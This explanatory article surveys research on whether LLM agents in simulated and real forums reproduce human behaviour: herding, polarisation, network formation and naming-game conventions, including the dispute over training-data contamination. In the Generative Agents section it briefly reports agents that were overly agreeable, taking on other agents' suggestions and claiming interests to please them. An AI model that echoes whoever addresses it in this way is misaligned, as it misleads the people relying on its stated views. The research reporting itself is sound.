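# Do AI agents repeat human online behaviour when they interact with each other?

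## What the question asks and which human habits it concerns

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to read its surroundings, choose actions such as posting or voting, and carry them out. Since 2022, researchers have placed groups of these agents on simulated forums and watched how they interact. Since January 2026, agents have also had public sites of their own. The best known is Moltbook, which is modelled on the forum site Reddit. People soon disputed how many of its posts came from agents.

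On Reddit, people post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. An account's karma is a running score based on those votes. Language models learned to write partly from forums like Reddit, so an obvious guess is that groups of agents will behave like forum users. In early 2026, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* called this an open empirical question. The guess combines two claims, that agents resemble people and that they do so because of the text they were trained on. Finding a resemblance would not by itself show that the training text caused it.

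### How an agent takes part in a forum

*OASIS* (2024), a simulator of Reddit and X that holds up to a million agents, has a fairly typical design. A database stores the users, posts, comments, votes and follows. A clock wakes each agent with a probability set for each hour of the day. A ranking program then picks posts and passes them to the language model as text, along with a description of the agent's character and a list of 21 possible actions, including posting, commenting, liking, disliking, following, muting and doing nothing. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. The software carries out the action and updates the database, which slightly changes the forum for the next agent to wake.

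The model's weights, the numbers set by training, ordinarily stay the same while agents use the forum. Anything an agent picks up there has to reach it as text, either in the feed or from a memory that the software keeps for it. In OASIS, that memory holds the posts the agent has seen, with their like counts, and its own past actions and reasons. *Shachi* (2025), a toolkit for building simulations of this kind, makes memory configurable. One configuration keeps a chat history with a window of five, and another keeps a buffer of three items. An agent with no memory cannot try to earn karma in any ordinary sense, because it never finds out how its last post did unless the platform shows it the score.

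The ranking program matters as much as the memory. For its Reddit mode, OASIS uses the formula that Reddit disclosed, which gives every post a "hot score" h:

h = log10(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t0) / 45,000

The letters u and d stand for upvotes and downvotes, t for the time of posting in seconds, and t0 for a fixed date in December 2005. The sign is +1 if upvotes lead, −1 if downvotes lead and 0 if they are level. Since 45,000 seconds is twelve and a half hours, a post needs ten times the net votes to keep level with one posted that much later. The sign affects the score far more than the number of votes does. For a post from the middle of 2026, the time term is about 14,400, while a million net votes add only 6. A new post with one net upvote lands near the top of the feed, one with level votes scores zero, and one with a net downvote lands at the bottom, so a single early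 vote can decide whether any person or agent reads the post.

### What training puts into the model

Pretraining comes first. In this stage the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus that includes human forum posts. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, wrote the probability of a text x as a product over its successive symbols s1 to sn:

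p(x) = p(s1) × p(s2 | s1) × … × p(sn | s1, …, sn−1)

Each factor is the probability of one symbol given everything before it, and training adjusts the model to assign high probability to real texts. To predict the tenth comment in a forum quarrel well, a model must have learned something about how such quarrels develop. Radford and colleagues speculated that a capable enough model would begin to perform the tasks demonstrated in its texts, such as translation and question answering, because doing so improves its predictions. A model could learn to write offended replies to strangers' posts in the same way.

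The formula also shows why the cause of forum-like behaviour is hard to identify. Each prediction depends on both what the model learned in training and the preceding text. An agent that adds an angry comment below nine angry comments may be repeating a pattern it learned in training or following the tone of the thread.

A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant through examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The assistants most people know have been through both stages, so comparisons of base models with post-trained ones are directly relevant to the question.

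### Forum text in the training data

Forums have contributed to the training of language models in more than one way. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues built a corpus called WebText from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least 3 karma. They took the score as a rough sign that readers had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". From 45 million links they obtained slightly over 8 million documents. Reddit users' votes therefore helped select the pages in GPT-2's training data, but the data did not include the Reddit threads themselves.

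*Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), includes 80 billion tokens from 378 million Reddit posts and comments written between December 2005 and March 2023, a little under 3 percent of the whole. Heavy filtering removed comments with fewer than 3 votes, comments shorter than 500 characters and everything from some 26,000 banned or adult communities. It also removed exact duplicates, partly to cut down on "copypasta", blocks of text that users paste repeatedly as a joke. The corpus stores each post and comment as a separate document because small test models trained that way scored better than models trained on whole threads.

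Any claim that agents pile on because they were trained on pile-ons has to account for those choices. The Reddit portion of Dolma has lost most of the short jabs, unpopular remarks and verbatim repetition, and it no longer shows who replied to whom. Threads may still enter training data through ordinary web pages, and other corpora may keep far more of this material. Outsiders can seldom check. *OLMo* (2024), which describes an open model trained on Dolma, notes that developers often release a model without its pretraining data.

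Since 2024 the largest developers have also paid for access. Hamilton (2024) reported in February of that year, in *Reddit has struck a $60m deal with Google*, that the agreement lets Google train its models on Reddit's posts. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* lists both training and displaying the content as uses. On 16 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced an agreement giving it access to the same stream of "real-time, structured, and unique content". Its announcement covers showing Reddit material in ChatGPT but does not mention training. However, The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) treats both agreements as part of a market in training data and puts their worth at hundreds of millions of dollars. Vargas (2026) reported in October, in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, that Reddit would test restricting the site to logged-in users, partly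 to keep AI companies from scraping it.

The training corpora contain some forum text. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows how much of the way people behave on forums is still reflected in that text after filtering.

### The four habits

Karma-seeking is posting to win approval. Researchers measure it in people by comparing how a user behaves after a well-received post and after an ignored one. They check whether the user returns sooner after the well-received post, or moves towards the subject and tone that won votes. High karma isn't enough to show karma-seeking, since a person may be popular without trying to be.

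A pile-on happens when many accounts criticise or attack one target within a short time. Researchers usually measure it by counting the distinct accounts that send the target hostile replies within a fixed period and comparing that count with the target's normal traffic. The result depends on which replies they judge to be hostile.

Meme spread is the passing of a phrase, image or joke from account to account. If the platform records who shared from whom, the path can be drawn as a tree. OASIS follows a 2018 study by Vosoughi and colleagues in measuring the tree's scale (how many users took part), depth (the longest chain of shares) and maximum breadth (the most users at any one step). When people retype a catchphrase, there is no record of who copied whom, so researchers instead count how many accounts use it for the first time each day.

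Polarisation is the movement of a population's opinions into separate camps, or growing hostility between camps. Surveys measure the first by asking people the same questions at two dates and comparing the spread of answers, and the second by asking how warmly people feel towards the other side. Social psychologists also use a narrower term, "group polarisation", for when people who already agree talk to each other and become more extreme. A moderately conservative group that becomes more conservative has polarised in this sense, but the population has split only if other people kept their views or moved the other way. Studies of agents use "polarisation" in both the broader and the narrower sense.

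### Knowing, acting and adding up

Agents can match people at three levels, and a match at one does not guarantee a match at the next. The first is knowing a norm. A model asked what happens to a newcomer who boasts on Reddit may correctly answer that the newcomer gets downvotes and sarcasm. The second is acting on the norm. Given a boastful post and a downvote button, the same model may downvote the post as people would, or it may write a kind reply or do nothing. The third is group behaviour. A thousand agents on one forum may not produce the same totals as a thousand people, even if each agent seems convincingly human on its own, because the totals depend on who sees what and in which order.

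Agents and humans can also produce similar totals through entirely different processes. On human platforms, comments per post follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few posts receive far more comments than the typical one. A program that doesn't use language can produce a similar distribution by choosing posts at random in proportion to the comments they already have, as long as new posts keep arriving. A heavy tail among agents is therefore a real similarity to human behaviour, but weak evidence of what is happening inside the agents.

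### One busy post, five explanations

Suppose an agent on a forum complains that its user has wiped its memory. By evening the post has four hundred comments, while the posts around it have two or three each.

The learned-norm explanation is that agents behave like forum users because they learned to do so in pretraining. Their training data includes many threads in which a grievance draws sympathy, jokes and a quarrel about whose fault it was, and they continue the pattern. Under the copying explanation, agents need not have learned these norms. A few agents commented for whatever reason, and each later agent saw a busy thread full of a certain kind of comment and added a similar one.

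Post-training is another possible explanation. It may have rewarded the model for answering people who bring it a problem, and a complaint looks like a problem, so each agent offers comfort and advice as it would to a customer. The platform might also be the main cause. If its ranking program shows every agent the same post first, and each agent makes one comment per visit, that post collects the comments regardless of its content. A human operator may also have told two hundred accounts to reply, or typed some of the comments personally.

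The count is four hundred in every case, and reading the comments may not reveal the cause. Nearly identical comments could mean that the agents copied each other, that one model gave the same answer to the same prompt four hundred times, or that a person supplied a script.

What separates the explanations is a change to one ingredient while the others stay fixed.

| Explanation | What to change | What should follow if it is right |
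|---|---|---|
| Learned norms | The forum text in the pretraining corpus | The likeness weakens in models that read less of it |
| Copying | The posts and comments that agents can see | The likeness fades when agents cannot see each other, and their behaviour follows whatever the experimenter plants |
| Post-training habits | The stage of training, base model against tuned | The likeness appears or disappears between the two |
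| Platform design | The ranking rule and the display of votes | The same agents produce a different pattern |
| Human operators | The instructions, and people's access to the accounts | The likeness goes once instructions are neutral and people cannot post |

Changing the training data is the most direct test of learned norms, but also the most expensive, because it means training models from scratch. Some such models already exist. *DataDecide* (2025), a project on predicting which training data works best, released models trained on 25 data recipes, including a version of Dolma without its Reddit portion. These models are small and were not built to run forum accounts. Even without the Reddit portion, the data still includes web pages that quote or resemble Reddit, so a null result would be hard to interpret.

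Votes are much easier to change. OASIS borrows a design that Muchnik and colleagues used on people in 2013 to detect herding, which means choosing an option because others chose it, beyond what one's own judgement supports. The experimenter sorts comments into three groups and gives them one initial upvote, one initial downvote or nothing. Later voters then vote freely, and any systematic gap between the groups' final scores comes from that first vote, because the groups were otherwise alike. On a forum that ranks by the hot score, the first vote changes how many agents see the item as well as what they think of it, so an experimenter who wants to isolate imitation has to hold exposure constant.

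Instructions are easy to overlook in a simulation because the researcher is the one who gives them. OASIS gives each agent a character description before the agent does anything. If the description makes an agent a fierce partisan and the agent then argues like one, it is following its instructions, and the resulting camps are partly a product of the simulation's design.

The explanations can also work together, which limits what any single test can show. Hiding other agents' comments leaves an agent with nothing to copy, but it also removes the cue that might have triggered a learned norm. Planting a nonsense word is a better test because no forum has ever used it, so the models cannot have learned it in training. Yet a model could still have learned from forums that people repeat local in-jokes, and repeat the word for that reason. Testing for this would require planting the same word among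 models trained on forum text and among models trained without it.

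## 2022 to 2025: simulated communities and the test of polarisation

Researchers first built simulated forums to help people design real ones. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) wanted to show designers what might go wrong in an online community before it had any members. In their tool, SimReddit, the designer entered the community's purpose, a few rules and about ten sample members, each with a name and a short description such as "a troll". GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020, expanded these members to a thousand and wrote posts and replies in their names.

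The model wrote the text, but ordinary code determined the shape of each thread. After every reply, the program chose at random whether to add another, with an average probability of about 65 percent, and it cut threads off after about eight replies. Members had no votes, no feed and no memory beyond the current thread. They had no chance to crowd into popular threads, so SimReddit can't show whether agents would do so.

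To test the realism of the text, Park and colleagues used GPT-3 to regenerate 50 subreddits from their stated goals and rules. They chose subreddits created after GPT-3's release so the model could not simply repeat them. They then showed judges a real conversation beside a generated one and asked which was real. The judges got it wrong 41 percent of the time, when pure guessing would have given 50 percent. In these short exchanges, GPT-3 imitated Reddit users somewhat better than paid workers, whose fake conversations fooled the judges 32 percent of the time. The error rate was 21 percent when GPT-3 wrote the conversations without seeing the description of the community.

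One generated exchange is hard to explain without learned norms, though it is only a single hand-picked example. GPT-3's training ended before the pandemic, and when the researchers asked it what COVID-19 was, its answer described a made-up constitutional amendment. Yet in a simulated forum about COVID vaccines, one member asked whether to get the shot and another advised dropping vaccines altogether. The training data contained no threads about COVID vaccines, and there was no earlier reply to imitate, so the attitude probably came from older arguments about flu shots.

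The trolls are weaker evidence, since many trolled because their descriptions called for it. Park and colleagues offered the tool as a way to see a range of things that could happen in a community, and did not claim to predict how one would develop.

### A party among 25 agents

In 2023 most of the same team gave agents a memory and a daily life. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 of them in a small simulated town for two days of game time. Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography. The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then used in ChatGPT, which, unlike GPT-3, had been through post-training.

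At every step of the game clock, the software writes down in plain sentences whatever an agent can see nearby and adds them to a list called the memory stream. The list soon grows too long for the model to read, so the software scores each memory and passes on only the highest-scoring ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the agent last used the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory forms. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking someone on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, then adds them.

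Reflection turns these notes into conclusions. It starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The software gives the model the agent's 100 latest memories and prompts it for the three questions it could best answer from them. The software then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model for insights and the memories that support them. It adds the insights to the stream, where later reflections can build on them. For example, the model can infer that a student called Klaus is devoted to his research from separate notes about him reading, writing and talking to a librarian.

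Planning keeps an agent from repeating itself. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12.30 and again at one. So the model drafts the day in five to eight parts, then divides those into hours and the hours into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. The software stores the plan in the same stream. At each step, the software prompts the model to decide whether the agent should continue with the plan or react to what it has just seen. If the reaction involves another agent, the two hold a conversation and each remembers it, so news can spread from one agent to another.

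Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café where she works, and gave another, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. Isabella invited customers and friends as she met them, and Maria invited Klaus. After two days, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party. Eight knew that an agent called Sam was running for mayor, which only Sam had known at the start. The researchers traced what each agent said it knew to a conversation in its memory, to rule out invention. Of the twelve agents who had heard about the party, five came, three said they had conflicting commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

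The paper calls this behaviour "believable" and tested that claim by interviewing the agents. One hundred people watched a replay of an agent's life and then ranked five sets of answers to questions such as what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. The full software produced one set, versions with parts removed produced three, and paid workers who had watched the replay wrote the fifth in character. The full version ranked first. The workers ranked fourth, with no significant difference between them and the version that had no memory. So memory, reflection and planning each help a model to stay in character. The study had no human town for comparison, so it can't show that 25 people would have spread the news at that speed or turned up in those numbers.

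The agents were also too agreeable. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspected that post-training had made the agents this agreeable. Agents that take on the interests of whoever talks to them seem unlikely to divide into hostile camps.

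### Friend counts and names

Agents also resembled people in the pattern of their connections. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) simulated a social network in which the only decision was whom to connect to. Agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo joined one at a time. Each newcomer saw all the existing members listed in random order, with a random three-character name and a friend count for each, and had to connect to a fixed number of them. There were no posts, biographies or memories.

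In network theory, a newcomer's chance of picking a member with k friends can be modelled as proportional to k^μ. If μ is 0, friend counts make no difference and the network is random. If μ is 1, the distribution of friends is heavy-tailed, as on human social media. If μ is above 1, a few members collect almost every link. The agents produced this last pattern, which is more lopsided than human networks.

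De Marzo and colleagues then hid the friend counts and expected a random network. Some agents, including late arrivals, still became far more popular than others. The researchers traced this to the agents' names. GPT-3.5 chose certain strings of characters more often, perhaps because they are more common in its training data, and since agents kept their names, the same agents benefited every time. To remove the effect, the researchers shuffled the agents' names at every step, while each agent kept its friends.

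| | Names stay fixed | Names reshuffled at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Friend counts shown | A few hubs take nearly all the links | Heavy-tailed network, close to human ones |
| Friend counts hidden | Wide differences in popularity, caused by names | Random network without large hubs |

In the reshuffled network of about 2,000 agents with visible friend counts, the share of agents with k friends fell roughly as k^−1.93, close to the exponent for Twitter. Hiding the counts removed the hubs, the few agents with very many friends. This fits the copying explanation, because a friend count reflects earlier agents' choices. But the model may also have learned from people that popular accounts are worth following.

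With fixed names, the network looked more like a human one when the counts were hidden than when they were visible, because the agents preferred certain letters.

### Opinions that drift towards the model's own

Polarisation was a harder test, because agents had to keep disagreeing. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave each of ten agents a name, age, job, political leaning and starting opinion about a claim known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a government conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, the software picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet, and the other read it and gave its current opinion. A separate model converted that reply into a score from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The agents ran on a version of GPT-3.5 and discussed 15 topics from science, history and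 common sense, each worded once as a true claim and once as a false one.

Opinions began evenly spread, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. When the claim was false, the average fell to −1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.60, so most agents came to reject the claim whatever character they were playing. When the claim was true, the average rose to 0.52. In one run, all ten agents started out strongly believing that global warming was a hoax, but they still ended at about −1.3.

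Ordinary persuasion can't easily explain that run. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical account of how opinions spread, each person's next opinion is a weighted average:

x_i(t+1) = a × Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − a) × x_i(0)

Here x_i(0) is person i's starting opinion, the x_j(t) are the current opinions of the people they listen to, the weights w_ij add up to 1, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how open the person is to influence. An average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it, so ten people who start at +2 stay at +2. The agents must have been responding to something besides one another's starting views. In a control run, agents that never met and only gave their opinion ten times also drifted towards the truth, which suggests that the drift came from the model itself.

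GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but work from 2026 finds the same kind of pull in some models. He et al. (2026) ran conversations over several rounds and concluded that models form opinions largely as the Friedkin–Johnsen formula predicts. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) finds that this is true of only some model families. It estimates an "anchor" for each agent, a position that keeps drawing the agent back. In some families the anchor is the agent's starting opinion and the group stays within its original range of opinions, while in others the anchor lies elsewhere and the group moves outside that range.

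Chuang and colleagues did get disagreement to last, by instructing agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss everything else. The standard deviation of the agents' opinions started at 1.49 and ended at 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. The researchers call this fragmentation and note that older simulations with hand-written rules produce it too. But the agents mostly kept the spread of opinion that the researchers had given them. The only sizeable increase, to 1.65, came with true claims and a memory that summarised past events.

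All 15 topics had right answers, and developers train assistants to correct falsehoods, so the drift might have been just fact-checking. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) instead studied political disagreements about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They generated 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters and staged debates between two or three agents, running each experiment 40 times. Some debates included an agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", to reveal the model's default view. After each round, the agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, without seeing one another's ratings. The main results came from GPT-3.5. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, behaved similarly.

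The partisan agents moved towards the default agent, which hardly moved. On three of the topics the default agent leaned Democratic, and the Republican agent shifted the most. Where the model had no clear leaning, the two sides converged midway between their positions. The same drift occurred when the default agent took no part in the debate.

Agents differed most clearly from people when they talked to their own side. Hobolt and colleagues put Labour and Conservative supporters in England into like-minded groups to discuss government policy, and the discussions increased polarisation. But when Taubenfeld and colleagues paired Republican agents with each other, the agents became more moderate. Pairs of Democrats also moved towards the model's default position.

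The researchers then changed the default agent's views to test whether the debaters' views would shift too. They asked a partisan agent 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral on the 2,000 answers. After training on Republican answers, the default agent's rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to as low as 1.9, depending on how much of the model they adjusted. The partisan debaters shifted in the same direction, although their biographies had not changed. This is strong evidence that the pull towards the default comes from the model's weights, but it doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training produced the original default.

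### Populations that divide

Other simulations did produce division. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, Ohagi (2024) had groups of agents discuss set topics in an echo chamber, where they heard opinions that reinforced their own. Ohagi reports that the agents moved towards extreme positions, the opposite of what Taubenfeld and colleagues saw in their like-minded pairs.

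In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger simulation, in which thousands of networked agents talked to one another about politics. The population polarised in a way they considered human-like. What appears to be a later version of the paper, cited in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), omits "human-like" from its title. The finding shows that large groups of agents need not reach consensus, but it does not by itself establish whether talking, sorting or the agents' initial descriptions contributed most to the polarisation.

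In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) kept their platform as simple as they could. They ran 500 agents on GPT-4o-mini and based each character on data such as age, income, religion and party from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. The model then added an occupation and hobbies. Over 10,000 steps, randomly chosen agents could post about a news story, repost or follow another account. Each agent's feed held ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five from others, and widely reposted material was more likely to appear.

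The agents mostly followed accounts from their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, (E − I) / (E + I), where E is the number of ties between groups and I is the number within them. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 8 percent of ties were between groups. Attention was also uneven. The top tenth of accounts had 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90 percent of the reposts.

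The paper also reports that more partisan accounts attracted slightly more followers. The average correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in follower numbers, and in one run the correlation was practically zero. Simulations with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 produced the same broad patterns.

The researchers then tried six changes to the platform, each in a stronger form than a company would be likely to adopt.

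| Change | Followers of the most-followed account | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts in time order | 56 | Party sorting no weaker; partisan accounts gain a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Reposts less concentrated; no measurable effect on party sorting |
| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | Ties across group lines rise to about 13 percent; partisan accounts lose much of their advantage |
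| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Agents follow and repost more; little change in party sorting |
| Hide biographies when agents choose whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

Much of the uneven attention came from how the platform ranked posts. When Larooij and Törnberg kept the same agents and characters but stopped ranking strangers' posts by popularity, the Gini coefficient for followers (0 is perfect equality, 1 means one account has every follower) fell from 0.83 to 0.51.

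Changes to the platform hardly affected party sorting. Agents that saw more posts from the other party still followed users from their own. Hiding biographies didn't reduce the sorting much either, perhaps because the posts revealed their authors' politics. The agents are therefore a likelier source of the sorting than the feed. The researchers had given them party loyalties, and the model's training data presumably included a great deal about how partisans treat one another.

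Researchers still use agents for this kind of trial, although how well the simulations represent people is disputed. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares interventions on agents before any are tested on people, because human studies are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Larooij and Törnberg recorded who followed whom, and a population can sort itself by party without anyone changing an opinion. Chuang et al. and Taubenfeld et al. recorded the opinions of agents that could not choose whom they talked to. The same agent could therefore drift towards the model's default view in one experiment and follow only members of its own party in another.

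When agents can choose their connections, they tend to choose agents similar to themselves. In *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks*, Hilbert describes a network that formed when researchers asked agents whom they would like to connect with, and finds it very similar to a well-known 2009 graph of political division among people. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, also found that similar agents connect with each other on Chirper.ai, a live social network for agents.

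It is less clear whether agents' opinions stay apart once they have grouped with like-minded agents. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates, like-minded pairs became more moderate, which suggests that they don't. Ohagi's work on echo chambers suggests that such grouping can even make agents more extreme. To test this, an experiment would need to let opinions and connections change together, then repeat the run with the connections fixed. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues propose a simulation in which language models handle both kinds of change.

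The two experiments also use assigned characters differently. A Republican agent in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation stays Republican for the whole run and only has to choose posts and accounts that suit it. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates, a Republican agent has to answer objections and then rate its own view, and most of the change in views comes in the first round. A biography may be enough to influence which posts and accounts an agent chooses, but not enough to keep its opinion from changing in a debate. Because the researchers assigned the sides in both experiments, neither can show that agents without assigned politics would form parties.

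Prompted confirmation bias goes further, because the researchers directly tell the agents to be stubborn. This is the main reason disagreement survives in Chuang and colleagues' experiment, so the result is better evidence of how well the model follows instructions than of how agents behave without such instructions.

The topic affects which opinion a group ends up with. If the model has a firm view, as it does on whether the climate is warming, the group tends to move towards it. If the model has none, the group may settle in the middle. This depends partly on every agent running on the same model and so sharing the same default view. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) discusses a set of debates from 2025 in which agents also converged, because of an imbalance between accepting and rejecting arguments. The researchers who ran those debates named their uniform agents and the lack of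 a realistic network as the main limitations. A population that mixed models with opposing defaults might stay divided for longer.

Group size may account for some of the remaining difference between debates of three agents and networks of thousands. Flint et al. (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can magnify a model's bias, create a new one or overturn the preference a single agent would show. These effects change nonlinearly with the number of agents, so a drift measured in a small debate may not continue at the same rate, or even in the same direction, in a large population.

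## 2025: the dispute over whether agents repeat published results

The research on group size grew out of an experiment that much of the same team published in *Science Advances*. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether agents that only meet in pairs can settle on a word that the whole group uses, and the agents did. Two critics objected that the models might simply be repeating what they had read, since researchers have published for decades on the game the agents played.

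The critics worry about data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data already contains the result that an experiment is meant to discover. This concern applies well beyond one game, because training data includes research on herding, polarisation and viral posts as well as the forums where these occur. An agent could in principle repeat the published findings rather than imitate how people behave on the forums.

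### How the naming game works

The naming game is older than language models. In the standard theoretical version, each agent keeps a list of words for an object. A speaker says a random word from its list. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. Repeated meetings eventually leave everyone with the same word. Centola and Baronchelli ran a version with human volunteers in 2015, and their groups also reached agreement.

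In the version for language models, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a pool of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50. The only history in an agent's prompt is its own last five rounds, with its choice, its partner's choice and its points for each. The prompt describes the game as 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, gives each player the goal of maximising its own points, and does not mention a wider group. The software shuffles the list of letters before every choice, so agents can't agree just by picking the first letter.

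An example with four agents and two letters shows the difficulty. If Ada and Ben both pick F in their first meeting, while Cy and Dee both pick J, each agent gains 100 points and has no reason to change. When the software then pairs Ada with Cy, they pick different letters.

| Response to the mismatch | Letters now used by Ada, Ben, Cy, Dee | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their letter | F, F, J, J | If everyone always does this, the split is permanent. Four of the six possible pairs mismatch, so the average score is zero |
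| Both switch to the other's letter | J, F, F, J | Ada and Cy have swapped letters, and the group is still split two against two |
| Only Ada switches | J, F, J, J | J leads three to one. If Ben meets Dee next and only Ben switches, the whole group uses J |

Repeating whatever worked is the best habit for a fixed pair, but in a group it prevents agreement, as does constant switching. The group reaches a shared letter only if some agents switch while others keep their letter, and which letter wins depends on who switches. If Cy had switched instead of Ada, F would have taken the lead.

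Memory can create the difference, because an agent that has seen J in four of its last five rounds has more reason to stick with J than one that has seen it once. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), a study of naming games that mix several models, finds that language models assert the majority name in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly.

### Convergence, bias and committed minorities

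Flint Ashery and colleagues mostly used groups of 24 agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama, all released in 2023 and 2024. Groups converged on a single letter with all four models. This took no more than 15 rounds of the whole population for every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Llama 3 groups still agreed when the researchers raised the number of agents to 200 or the number of letters to 26.

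Groups settled on some letters far more often than others. When Llama 3 groups could choose any letter of the alphabet, they settled on A, which single agents already preferred. The researchers then offered only Q and M, and most groups settled on M, even though single agents with an empty memory chose the two about equally often.

| Model | Single agents choosing M at the start | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
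|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Claude's result is weak evidence of a bias, because 40 flips of a fair coin would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8 percent of the time. The Llama results are strong evidence of one.

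The researchers call this collective bias, and they traced it to how a model responds to its memory. A Llama 3.1 agent that had mismatched twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next in 85 percent of cases. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q in only 45 percent. A model with no preference between the letters would give the same figure both times. The model therefore already had a preference, which did not show when its memory was empty but appeared once the agents had interacted.

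The last two columns of the table come from a test of how firmly agreement holds. The researchers started groups in full agreement on one letter, then introduced committed agents, which always played the other letter. Once there were enough committed agents, everyone else switched. Centola and colleagues ran this kind of test with people in 2018 and found a threshold of about 25 percent of the group. Claude's threshold was close to that, at 21 percent. The other models' thresholds ranged from one agent in 48 (2 percent) to 16 in 24 (67 percent, a majority). Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

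Agent groups resemble human groups in having a tipping point, but not in where it falls, which depends heavily on the model and even on the letter.

### The objection and the reply

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) first pointed to a line in the simulation's code that prunes an agent's list of words after a match, as in the theoretical game. This makes another match on the same word more likely by construction, so they considered it trivial that agents kept choosing that word.

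Their main objection was contamination. They showed 14 models the rules from the original prompt, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". Most models recognised a coordination game, in which players gain by choosing the same thing. Most also answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting the global outcome, though many still got it right.

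Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the experiment can't distinguish agents that organise themselves as people do from agents that match the description to what they have read about such games. They thought replacing the letters with odd symbols wouldn't help, because the game's structure would still be recognisable. A convincing test would need a game that no model had ever read about, or strict control over the training data. They added that people have a similar problem, because economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than other people.

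Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, re-examined the models' answers. GPT-4.1 had predicted that the two players would "lock in" the first choice they matched on, and had taken "globally" to mean the end of a two-player game. The researchers then asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. If agents did lock in their first match, they would stay split permanently, like Ada, Ben, Cy and Dee in the first row of the table, so the strategy the models recited would have prevented the result it was supposed to explain.

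The reply also argues that agents following a memorised script would keep a letter once everyone used it, so a committed minority could not have made them switch. A script also would not explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q unprompted, or why different models favour different letters.

Both sides agree that contamination could spoil experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Informal tests by Flint Ashery and colleagues in early 2024 suggested this risk, because most models' answers cited published research as the basis for their choices.

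### Which arguments hold up

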